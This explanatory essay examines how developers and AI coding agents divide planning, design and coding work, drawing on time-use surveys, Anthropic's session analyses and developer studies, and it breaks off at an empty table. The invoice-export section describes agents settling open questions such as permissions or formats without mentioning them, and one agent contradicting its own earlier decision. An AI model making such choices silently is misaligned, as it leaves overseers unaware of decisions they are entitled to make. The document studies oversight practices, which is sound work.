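# How people and AI agents divide software work, and whether design discussion grows as coding is automated

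## What does building software involve besides writing code?

Software development is the work of deciding what a program should do, writing it, and keeping it working for the people who use it. Since 2022, AI tools have taken over more and more of the writing. Coding agents now write much of the code for well-defined tasks. These are AI systems that read and edit a program's files, run commands and tests, and continue until they finish a task or need a person. Many engineers say their own work has moved towards deciding what to build and checking what the agent built. If so, they may also spend more of their time discussing design. Whether they do depends partly on how much of the job was coding in the first place, which is less clear than it seems.

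### One feature, from request to release

Suppose a dental clinic uses an appointment-booking program and asks the company that makes it for text-message reminders. The receptionist tells someone in customer support, who passes the request to a program manager. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, described how Microsoft divided the work from there: program managers choose and prioritise features and write the specifications, developers write code from those documents, and testers turn the same documents into test cases. (A specification is a written statement of what software must do and how one will know that it does it. Job titles vary between firms, and in a small one the same person may hold all three jobs.)

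The program manager goes back to the clinic with questions. How long before the appointment should the message go out? Does every patient get one, or only those who agreed to it? Can a patient cancel by replying? The receptionist probably hasn't thought about most of this. Answering these questions is the requirements stage. On many teams, the discussion happens in a shared list called an issue tracker. According to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), developers use it to describe tasks and discuss requirements until they agree on what to implement.

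The developers then choose a design. The program could create each reminder at the moment of booking, or it could check every hour for upcoming appointments. The first approach is simple, but if a patient moves an appointment, the old reminder still goes out. The hourly check avoids that but puts more load on the database. Whoever wrote the booking code should take part in this discussion, because much of the relevant knowledge exists only in that person's head. LaToza and colleagues found that developers avoided design documents where they could, explored the code directly, and asked a teammate when that failed, preferably face to face. Their respondents averaged 8.4 unplanned face-to-face meetings a week with teammates and 2.6 with people outside the team.

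One developer now takes the job and opens a branch, a separate line of the codebase where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else. The developer saves the work as commits, small reversible sets of changes, each with a short description. People talk less at this stage. In the same Microsoft survey, developers who spent more of their time writing new code spent less time communicating about code.

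When the code seems to work, the developer submits a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to the main codebase. Other developers review it, ask for modifications, and eventually merge it. A reviewer might ask what happens to a clinic with branches in two time zones, and if nobody knows, the developer has to go back to the program manager to settle the requirements. The tester checks that a cancelled appointment triggers no message, and reports failures to the developer. If the specification doesn't make clear whether something is a failure, the tester has to ask the program manager too.

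Finally, the company puts out a release, a version of the software packaged for its users, with a version number and a list of changes. Support staff tell the clinics about it. A week later, a patient gets a reminder at three in the morning, and the feature enters maintenance, which lasts as long as anyone uses it. Maintenance takes up a large part of the job. In a survey by LaToza and colleagues, developers reported spending 49% of their time fixing bugs, 36% writing new features and 15% making code easier to maintain.

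Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, sort all this into three layers: deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, integrating the code and answering for the result. They stress that these are layers, not phases, because people switch between them throughout a project, as happened with the time-zone question. They put design in the executing layer, next to implementation, though a team would still discuss a design choice like the one between the two reminder approaches. Growth in "deciding", as they use the word, is therefore not quite the same as growth in design discussion.

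### How much of the week was coding?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that writing code was never the bottleneck, the stage that limits the output of the whole process. As evidence, they quote *Today was a Good Day*, a 2019 paper by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, which summarised earlier studies as finding that developers spend anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. Meyer, Barr and colleagues also collected 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft about how they had spent their workdays.

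A range that wide mostly reflects differences in what the researchers measured. In the 2019 paper's data, coding takes about a sixth of the workday if it means only writing code, and about half (48%) if it also includes bug fixing, testing, code review, specification and documentation. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (Russo et al., 2021) reproduces the paper's breakdown of a typical workday: coding 17%, meetings 15%, bug fixing 14%, email 10%, testing 8%, code review 5%, specification 3% and documentation 1%, with the rest going to breaks, interruptions, helping colleagues and so on. (Russo et al.'s running text gives coding as 15%.) Thomas Zimmermann, one of the 2019 paper's co-authors, gave similar figures in a Microsoft Research podcast (2019): about half the day goes to development-related activities, but only 96 minutes to writing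 code on a good day and 66 on a bad one, or 20% and 14% of an eight-hour day.

The top of the range probably comes from *Patterns of developers behaviour* (Astromskis, Bavota and colleagues, 2017), which found that about 61% of time went to development activities. The researchers installed logging software on the workstations of six developers at one company that makes control systems for machinery. The software couldn't distinguish reading a file from editing it, so both counted as development. It also recorded only activity on the computer, so a long meeting left a gap in the log, and the researchers treated any gap of 14 minutes or more as a break between working sessions. The 61% is therefore a share of time at the computer, which is much less than the full working week.

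The 9% may come from observations and interviews by Goncalves and colleagues, which *The Work Life of Developers* (Meyer, Barton and colleagues, 2018) summarises. They found that developers spent 45% of their time collaborating, 32% seeking information and 9% using software process tools. If so, the 9% is a poor measure of coding, because reading code to find something out could be counted as seeking information. Both attributions are likely but not certain, since they rest on matching numbers.

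Meyer, Barton and colleagues also logged activity on the computers of 20 developers at four firms, and asked them about their time away from the keyboard. Coding took 21% of their time, again with reading included, and collaboration took 24.4%. Another 12% went to remote-desktop sessions that the researchers couldn't classify, so the true coding figure may be higher. In *Time Warp* (2025), Microsoft developers reported spending 11% of their week coding and another 9% debugging. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports that those developers wanted to spend about 20% on coding. It also finds that, across the literature, surveys with finely divided categories put active coding at roughly 11–16%, while broad definitions that include debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) put it above 60%.

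| Study | Method | What counted as coding | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Time Warp* | Survey, Microsoft | Coding, with debugging separate | 11% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2019 | Survey, Microsoft | Coding, with bug fixing separate | 17% |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2018 | Computer logs plus self-reports, four firms | Reading, editing and navigating code | 21% |
| Astromskis and colleagues | Computer logs, one firm | Development activities, reading included | 61% |

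Survey results can also depend on how close developers are to a release. LaToza and colleagues found that the mix of bug fixing and new features shifted with the number of months remaining. They also cite a diary study in which thirteen developers logged their hours for a year, and even those officially in a coding stage spent only half their time coding.

The narrow figures are more useful than the 61% for asking what agents change. But agents also debug, write tests and read code, so they could take over a good deal more of the week than the 11–21% that developers spent on coding itself.

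### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues distinguish three generations of AI coding tools. Each asks for something different from the person using it.

Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. The developer still has to know what the next piece of code should do, where it belongs and whether the suggestion is right. For the clinic's reminders, a developer would choose the hourly check, open the right file, begin a function and let the tool suggest the body.

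Synchronous agents, such as Claude Code running on the developer's own machine, write and edit code while the developer supervises. The developer gives the agent a goal, then corrects it as it works. For example, a developer could ask for appointment reminders, see the agent writing code that creates each reminder when the appointment is booked, and stop it to explain that appointments can be moved. The goal can be vague at the start because the developer is there to clarify it.

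Asynchronous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, take a task and return finished changes later, often as a complete pull request. Because nobody watches them work, the person has to give more detailed instructions in advance. Ideally, the person hands over a scoped task, whose goal, limits and test of completion are already settled. For example, a task to add appointment reminders might specify that messages go out 24 hours ahead, only to patients who agreed to them and never for cancelled appointments, and that certain tests must pass. The agent will either guess at whatever the instructions leave out or come back and ask. In the workflow that Demirer and colleagues model, a human still reviews the pull request before it's merged.

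As of December 2026, the strongest agents can often complete a programming job that would take a skilled person a full day or longer, and they can work in teams. They could easily build something like the reminder feature once the details are settled. But the feature would still have to be released to the clinics, and Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted these tools increased their code output far more than their releases.

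### Three ways for design discussion to grow

Design discussion here means the exchange, between people or between a person and an agent, that settles what to build and which approach to take. It includes the program manager's questions to the clinic, the argument about hourly checks, and a developer's typed exchange with an agent about the same choice. It doesn't include a reviewer pointing out a misspelt variable or most of what happens in a status meeting.

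None of the time-use surveys above has a category for design discussion. In the 2019 Microsoft figures, specification alone took 3% of the day, while specification plus every meeting and every email took 28%. Design discussion before agents presumably took somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to be a good baseline. Meyer and colleagues found that developers saw meetings as unproductive only during development phases, and that meetings were common and constructive during planning, specification and release. According to a summary of the paper by DX, a firm that gathers developers' feedback on their work, good days had about half an hour less collaboration than bad ones. A team could easily have more design discussion, find it worthwhile, and still complain about the time it takes.

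The claim that design discussion grows as agents take over coding comes in three versions, and people tend to slide between them:

- It takes up a larger share of working time.
- It takes up more hours in total.
- People talk more with each other about design.

Design discussion can become a larger share of the work without taking more time. In an invented example, the reminder feature takes 30 hours of human work: 6 of design discussion, all of it between people, 14 of coding, and 10 of review, testing and release. Design discussion is 20% of the total. If an agent does the coding and the developer spends 2 hours supervising it, the total falls to 18 hours. Design discussion still takes 6 hours, but its share rises to 33%.

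Total hours depend on what the company does with the 12 hours it has saved. For example, a team might work 150 hours a week and build five such features.

| | Hours worked | Features | Hours of design discussion | Share of time | Hours between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before agents | 150 | 5 | 30 | 20% | 30 |
| Agents, smaller team, same output | 90 | 5 | 30 | 33% | 30 |
| Agents, same team, more output | 150 | 8.3 | 50 | 33% | 50 |
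| Same, with half the discussion moved to agents | 150 | 8.3 | 50 | 33% | 25 |

When the team shrinks, only the share rises. When the team stays the same size and builds more, the total hours rise too. In the last row, both rise, but colleagues discuss design with each other less than before because developers now ask the agent what they used to ask a teammate.

All of these cases assume that review, testing and release still take 10 hours per feature, which may be too optimistic. If checking the agent's work raised that to 24 hours, the feature would take 32 hours in all, more than it did without the agent, and the share of time spent on design discussion would fall to 19%.

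## Which decisions do people make, and which do agents make?

In the clinic example, a developer could choose between the two reminder designs with a colleague or with an agent. Records of real sessions give some idea of how much people leave to the agent. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, analysed about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026, for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). They concluded that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That's a fair summary of the averages, but the agent still made about 30% of the decisions they classed as planning.

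### How the researchers counted decisions

A Claude model, rather than a researcher, reads each session's transcript and lists the meaningful decisions in it. It sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and in what language, which commands to run), and assigns each one to either the person or Claude. The researchers can then calculate the person's share of the planning decisions and of the execution decisions in each session.

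Suppose the developer at the booking company asks for text-message reminders 24 hours ahead, sent by an hourly check through the program's existing messaging library, with tests for moved and cancelled appointments. For this invented session, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Kind | Made by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send reminders 24 hours ahead | Planning | Developer |
| Check hourly instead of creating reminders at booking | Planning | Developer |
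| Stop when the tests for moved and cancelled appointments pass | Planning | Developer |
| Skip patients with no mobile number on file | Planning | Agent |
| Use the existing messaging library | Execution | Developer |
| Put the new code in its own file | Execution | Agent |
| Write the database query a certain way | Execution | Agent |
| Mark each appointment once its reminder has gone out | Execution | Agent |
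| Run all the program's tests at the end | Execution | Agent |

The developer made three of the four planning decisions (75%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%). Across the real sessions, the averages were about 70% and 20%.

The table counts every decision once, regardless of how hard it would be to change or how long it took to make. Choosing the wrong design could mean rebuilding the feature, while the rule about mobile numbers would take a minute to change. The team may have argued about the hourly check for a whole afternoon before the developer typed those two words into the prompt.

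The transcript would not include that argument, the program manager's questions to the clinic, or the earlier decision to build reminders at all. The classifier would attribute the choice of 24 hours to the developer, although the receptionist made it. So the true human share of planning is probably higher than 70%. Transcripts also don't record how much people talked to each other to reach those decisions.

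Some decisions are also hard to assign to just one side. If the agent lays out both reminder designs and recommends the hourly check, and the developer types "yes", the decision could reasonably be credited to either of them. Many developers plan this way, so the 70% could change quite a bit depending on whether the classifier counts a "yes" as the developer's decision or the agent's.

There is little published evidence on how accurately the model labels decisions. More than 90% of the sessions it labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes in the automatic usage logs, but that only tests the labels for types of work. Anthropic reports that its classifiers in general agree with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions", which is a low bar. The company adds that even human labels might not be a reliable standard, because the sessions can be so long and complicated.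 The gap between 70% and 20% is wide enough to remain even if many sessions were misclassified, though a five-point difference would not be.

A trend would best show whether people's work is moving towards deciding. The main report gives only a single average for the seven months, so it doesn't show whether people's share of the planning decisions rose or fell. The study also covers only interactive use, and leaves out Claude Code inside other companies' editors, runs that a user starts with a single command, and automated pipelines. The researchers acknowledge that non-interactive use is a substantial part of the total. In such runs, the person has to make any planning decisions beforehand, and the agent makes the remaining decisions.

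Anthropic is also studying its own product, and has a commercial interest in the finding that people stay in charge and that skilled people get more out of the tool. It has started to give outsiders some access. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic kept the right to review their work for user privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. An outside team could repeat the decision count under the same arrangement.

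Some evidence from outside the company is consistent with this. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, sorted sessions by how the person behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects what the agent produces. "Vague requesters", who give loose instructions and leave decisions to the agent, were less common. Nitpickers were the most common type even in vibe coding, where people leave the writing of the code to the agent, accounting for 36.7% of those sessions. Their stable goals fit with people making most of the planning decisions, but their corrections also affected execution, so they didn't leave the agent to make every decision about how to do the work.

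### How far the agent goes on one prompt

A typical session in the June 2026 study had about four prompts. Each prompt led to an average of ten actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a command. Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn, or roughly 10,000 words over the session. Any long deliberation over what to build probably happened mostly outside the session.

The number of actions Claude took per prompt varied with who made the decisions. When the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. An agent that does the planning may run for longer because it has less reason to stop and ask. But people may also hand over planning mostly on jobs that need many steps anyway. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

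The researchers also had the model rate each user's expertise at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude more often corrected the other. The rating covers expertise in the subject of the task, which may have nothing to do with programming. In one example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

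A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they were working on. Once the researchers controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. That compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with 140% more actions and more than five times the output before the controls.

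Experts also succeeded more often. The researchers called a session a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript held at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests or a commit that matched the work. After adjusting for the kind of task and user, they found these outcomes:

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
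| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success, in sessions that hit trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Novices also gave up more easily, with 19% of their troubled sessions failing without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A coding background mattered much less, and people in other occupations did nearly as well as software engineers.

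The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, which weakens this result. When Claude keeps correcting the user, the user will look inexpert and the session will often look unsuccessful too. The researchers' controls can't remove that overlap. Still, the result makes sense. Someone who knows that clinics move appointments all the time will ask for the hourly check in the first prompt, or will at least notice when the agent builds the other design. The planning decisions depend on knowledge from outside the session, whether it came from years of work or from a conversation with the receptionist the day before.

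If people were increasingly using agents to work out what to build, planning sessions might have become more common over the seven months. The researchers classified each session as one of nine types. Over the whole period, 25% of sessions built something new, 26% fixed something broken, and 14% planned a change or explored how an existing system worked. The clearest change was in fixing, which fell from 33% of sessions in October to 19% in April. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing documents together rose from about 10% to 20%.

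By subtraction, everything else (building, testing, directing other agents, planning and exploring) fell from about 43% of sessions to about 40%. Planning could have grown within that group only if something else in it shrank, and there's no sign of a large shift towards planning. New users may also partly explain the change in session types, because managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups outside software. The tasks also got bigger, or at least more valuable. The researchers compared them with freelance job postings and estimated that the average session's value rose by 27%.

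### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

Anthropic's own staff did bring more design work to Claude Code in an earlier period. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and compared 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

In the interviews, engineers said they delegated work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, and work where code quality didn't matter much, such as throwaway debugging code. Some used Claude for simple problems in areas they didn't know well. One knew little about Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and relied on Claude to use it. Others preferred to use Claude in areas they knew well, where they could tell if the output was wrong. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as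 clever in a dangerous way, something a talented but junior engineer might suggest.

Explaining a task to Claude could take longer than doing it. One engineer wouldn't bother using Claude for a task that would take less than ten minutes. Another described a "cold start problem": Claude lacked the engineer's extensive knowledge of how the team's codebase worked, and writing it all into a prompt took longer than making the change. At the booking company, for example, a developer might remember something Claude wouldn't know, such as that one large clinic enters its appointments in a different time zone.

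The people interviewed kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with any design decision that called for taste or knowledge of the organisation. One said, "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design." In the survey, high-level design and planning was among the less common daily uses of Claude, and respondents reported the smallest productivity gains there. But many of those interviewed said they kept changing this division of work as the models improved.

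More than half of the respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They chose from five bands, and the survey didn't define the phrase, so some may have taken it to mean work that needed no checking and others work that needed only a quick look. The first question was for the respondent's name, which could have made staff more positive about their employer's product. The people who chose to answer may also have had stronger opinions about Claude than those who didn't.

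Between February and August, the share of staff's Claude Code transcripts that involved code design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%, and the share that involved implementing new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. These are shares of the work that staff brought to Claude Code, so the first increase doesn't show that design work as a whole grew tenfold.

The rise may have happened because engineers were building more and so had more design questions. Or they may have had the same questions as before and started asking the agent. In February, a developer might have discussed the two reminder designs with a teammate and then asked Claude Code to write the one they chose. By August, the same developer might have asked Claude Code to compare the two. The transcripts would then include a new design conversation, even though the amount of design discussion hadn't changed and the teammate was no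 longer involved. This is quite plausible, since some staff said in interviews that they now took many of the questions they once asked colleagues to Claude.

A third possibility is that staff had already been discussing designs with Claude in the ordinary chat product and moved those conversations to Claude Code. Claude Code came out only in February 2025, so the starting figure of 1.0% comes from a time when people were still learning what the tool was good for. A transcript could also count under more than one type of task. If agents became able to plan a feature and then build it in one session, that session would raise the figures for both tasks.

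Anthropic notes that it sampled proportionally, so it could measure changes in the mix of tasks but not in their total volume, and that the shift could reflect better models or different habits. The rise from 1.0% to 9.9% is decent evidence that engineers began to involve the agent in design, but it could just as easily mean that they delegated design as that people deliberated more.

People were also stepping in less often. The average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the agent's longest unbroken run of actions rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The later study's figure of ten actions per prompt is an average over all prompts from the general public, whereas 21.2 is the average of each transcript's longest run among the company's staff, so the lower figure doesn't mean that agents became less independent. If engineers were spending more time on design in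 this period, they weren't doing it by sending more messages per session.

All of these findings involve models now well over a year old. The engineers who kept design for themselves in August 2025 were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

### Where experienced developers disagree

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the same question outside Anthropic. They began with what four well-known engineers (Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison) had published in 2025 about their own work with agents. Although the four differed on much else, they all set the goal themselves, made the decisions about architecture, and took responsibility for the result regardless of who had written the code.

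The first disagreement is over how to arrive at a specification. Hashimoto asks the agent for a plan without any code, and reviews it before letting the agent start. Steinberger works out the feature in discussion with OpenAI's Codex, and for tricky jobs has a second model criticise the result. For visual work, Steinberger often makes a deliberately vague request and changes course as the work appears on screen. Ronacher neither needs nor trusts the AI's answers, but talks designs over with it because the back-and-forth exposes mistakes. Willison leans more towards writing the specification alone and in detail, because checking the agent's code takes much less effort when Willison has already chosen the approach.

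They also disagree about reading the code. Hashimoto won't ship code without understanding it, and otherwise throws it away, even if it fixes the problem. By the end of 2025, Steinberger no longer read most of the code and relied on knowing how the parts of the system fitted together. They also differ on how much access agents should have. Willison recommends running agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network connections they can reach. Steinberger gives the coding agent access to an entire projects folder, and has built a separate assistant with access to everything on all of Steinberger's computers.

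All four accept responsibility, but it means different things in practice. For Willison, it means delivering code that the developer has proved to work. Hashimoto makes a final judgment before shipping, while Steinberger looks after the architecture and checks selectively. Ronacher mainly argues that responsibility never passes to the agent.

Steinberger counts the choice of programming language and outside software components among the important decisions these days, but the classifier in Anthropic's June 2026 study treats the choice of language as execution rather than planning. The choice rarely comes up in an existing codebase, because it was made long ago. In a new project, it can shape years of work, yet a person who left it to the agent would still appear under this classification to have done all the planning.

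Four prominent engineers may not be typical, so Ververs and colleagues followed up with a survey in August and September 2026 and kept 242 responses, 171 of them from people who used coding agents. They recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany, so the exact percentages don't carry over to developers in general. The survey asked who *should* do each of 19 tasks, so the answers mix what developers do with what they think is right. The table gives the agent users' answers for nine of the tasks.

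| Task | Human alone or mainly | About equally | Agent alone or mainly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| What a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| What counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a specification or plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
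| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into chunks that a human can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing a change and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The tasks in the top three rows cover much of what Anthropic's researchers meant by planning, and large majorities of respondents reserve them for people. The percentages are shares of respondents, so the 83% in the second row isn't comparable with people's 70% share of planning decisions.

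Design discussion fits best in the fourth row, where the answers are much more divided. Nearly half of the agent users (46%) would give the agent at least an equal part in developing and criticising a plan, though many of them presumably still want to decide for themselves what the task must achieve. A developer can keep the final say on a design and still discuss it mostly with an agent. More design discussion therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that people talk more with each other, which is the third version of the claim.

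The researchers also used the writings of the four engineers to predict how people would answer. They expected agent users to assign two tasks to humans, judging which information matters and splitting work into chunks, but found that users shared both with the agent. They attribute this to agents getting better at managing information and planning. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison is between four bloggers from 2025 and 171 mostly different people from 2026, so some of the change may come from who was answering. Respondents who didn't use agents favoured humans much more strongly on nearly every task. For example, 72% of them thought that people should mainly or wholly develop and criticise the plan, compared with 54% of users.

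Ververs and colleagues asked respondents whether they would rather divide the work, leaving the agent alone and judging what it hands back, or collaborate with it throughout, which requires continuous attention but gives them a better grasp of the result. For a familiar task that was easy to check, 34% of agent users leaned towards collaborating. For an unfamiliar part of the system, or one with subtle requirements, 78% did. Among those who preferred to divide the work, one said "The dream is 0% collab 100% divide," and another wanted the agent to stop at checkpoints and raise a small number of material decisions.

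## How is a task prepared before an agent carries it out?

A developer who wants an agent to work unsupervised has to decide more of the task's details in advance, and ordinary requests leave many of them open. Suppose a company sells office supplies online, mostly to small businesses, and customers can see their invoices on its website. Several want to download the invoices for their accountants, so the program manager writes a one-line task: "let customers export their invoices".

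### What the request leaves open

A programmer coding the invoice download button by hand would discover the gaps one at a time. The programmer has to pick a file format. Each customer account turns out to have several logins, so someone has to decide whether a warehouse assistant may download every invoice. The database still contains deleted invoices. It also stores times in UTC, the international standard time, so some dates in the export don't match the dates on screen. The finished export then times out for the largest customer, which has 200,000 invoices.

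At each of these points, the programmer can stop and ask the program manager or somebody in finance. An agent has to make the same choices, but it may make them all in a few minutes without stopping to ask.

| Open question | When a programmer runs into it | What an agent might choose without mentioning it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | Adding the button | A spreadsheet file, though the accountants wanted PDFs |
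| Permissions | Looking up an account's invoices | Anyone who can log in may export everything |
| Deleted invoices | Seeing them in the database | Include them all |
| Time zones | Comparing the export with the screen | UTC, which moves a New York invoice from late on 31 March into April |
| Large accounts | Testing on the biggest customer | Build the whole file at once, which fails for that customer |

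Most of these choices would be defensible, but the program manager might never learn that a choice was made. Programmers also make choices without telling anyone, but they do so more slowly and have more chances to reconsider. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave such gaps unresolved.

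Agents can also settle the same question differently in different parts of a project. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where all three researchers work. One developer had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere, which left "a hodgepodge of a project". Similarly, the invoice export might use the customer's time zone while the monthly statement uses UTC. Today's models are probably more consistent, but consistency doesn't help an agent work out whether the warehouse assistant should see the bills.

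### From a goal to a plan

The developer starts by stating the goal and the reason for it, which is that customers need to give their accountants a quarter's invoices at a time. The agent can already tell from this that dates matter and that the files have to be readable outside the website.

The next step is to gather context. Some of it may already be in a file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session. A developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues called this file "the most important asset". Other context is harder for an agent to find. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about how they use agents' plans. One had received a plan that was unworkable because of a network restriction described deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only in someone's head. In the invoice example, somebody in finance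 might know that "deleted" covers both mistakes, which nobody should see again, and cancelled invoices, which accountants still need. The developer will only find that out by asking, so preparing a task for an agent can still require a conversation between people.

Once a draft specification is written, the developer asks the agent for a plan. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the relevant files, traces how data moves through the program, and proposes which files to change and how. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists the points where such tools require a human decision. In plan mode, Claude Code and Cursor won't edit anything until a person approves the plan, but the developer has to choose that mode. Several of the people Felder and colleagues interviewed skip it for small changes.

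The developer then challenges the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this co-planning, and describe developers asking an agent why it wanted two classes or why it laid out the folders that way. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer stopped explaining and wrote the crucial lines of code as an example. Others split the work into small pieces that they could test separately, so that the agent had fewer gaps to fill. In the invoice example, the developer might ask how the plan would handle 200,000 invoices. The agent proposes building large exports in the background and emailing the customer a link, which raises the question of who can open the link and for how long.

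Developers often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when giving it would take more effort than the agent saved. One told the agent to use Python even when that seemed obvious, while another complained that a high-level plan produced high-level code. Two studies from 2025 also describe developers staying closely involved. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, the study found that experienced developers rarely vibe code. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers work on 33 open issues with an agent inside their code editor. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that this study linked success to active, repeated involvement.

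Some developers have the agent ask the questions instead. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise agents. The researchers then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, in which some developers described having an agent interview them about a feature until it fully understood what they wanted. Others had one model write a plan and a second criticise it until the two agreed. Such criticism could easily reveal the problem of large accounts, but the two models could also agree on the wrong rule for deleted invoices if neither had the finance team's information.

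### The improved specification

After these conversations, the specification might read:

> Customers can download their invoices for a chosen period to pass to an accountant.
>
> - The customer chooses between a spreadsheet file with one row per invoice and a zip file of PDFs.
> - Only users with the billing role can export, and only from their own company's account.
> - Cancelled invoices appear, marked "cancelled", but invoices that staff deleted as mistakes do not.
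> - Dates follow the customer's time zone, as on the printed invoice.
> - Exports of more than 1,000 invoices run in the background, and the customer gets an email with a link that works for seven days and requires a login with the billing role.
> - The work must not change how the program numbers or stores invoices, or redesign the invoice page.
>
> The work is finished when tests show that:
>
> - the program refuses a user without the billing role;
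> - a New York invoice from 11 pm on 31 March falls in March;
> - a cancelled invoice appears and a deleted one does not;
> - the largest account's export finishes within ten minutes.
>
> Someone in finance must also open one export of each kind and confirm that an accountant could use it.

Park and colleagues found that developers on Reddit tell agents what not to change by listing non-goals alongside goals. Before prompting the agent, one developer writes a "change contract" that states which files the agent may edit, how the result should behave and what the agent must not touch.

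The acceptance criteria come last in the specification, but the developer should settle them before the agent writes any code. Teaching slides from UT Austin treat approving a plan and accepting the result as separate decisions, and recommend naming the evidence needed for acceptance when approving the plan. Otherwise the developer may accept an export just because it looks fine. The agent can check the first four criteria itself, but the check by finance needs a person.

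While the agent ran, some of the people Park and colleagues observed watched it work, and others planned another task or watched YouTube. If the result is slightly wrong, the developer sends a follow-up prompt or fixes the code by hand. If the developer sees a fundamental problem while the agent is still working, they stop it and go back to planning. For example, if the New York invoice ends up in April, one more prompt would probably fix it. But if the company's program can't run jobs in the background, the plan itself has to change, and the developer may need to ask the program manager whether limiting the size of exports would be acceptable. One developer in the Microsoft study found that redirecting an agent halfway through didn't work, and that it was better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

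Planning is only part of this supervision. In the first 30 Reddit threads they coded, Park and colleagues marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents. Of these, 204 (18%) concerned planning and 366 (33%) concerned reviewing the agent's work. These figures give only a rough idea of how people divide their effort, because they count passages rather than hours and come from threads chosen for discussing supervision at length.

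### Whether people read the plans

This preparation is of limited use if the developer approves the plan without reading it. Six of the ten practitioners that Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the code instead. One would read at most a page before accepting a plan, and later lost half an hour during a deployment to a problem explained in a section they had skipped. Another came to answer "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" because they had been asked for confirmation so often.

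Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to question. In an ordinary plan mode, the plan is mostly long text in a chat. Waypoint turns it into a document that separates the agent's assumptions, main decisions, rejected alternatives and the criteria for accepting each stage. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or edit the text, and the agent then revises the plan.

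Sixteen people, mostly working developers but also four students and two researchers, planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager: a trash folder from which users could restore bookmarks, and a way for users to order their lists by hand. Each participant planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the usual plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then implemented all 32 plans without human help.

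| | Usual plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
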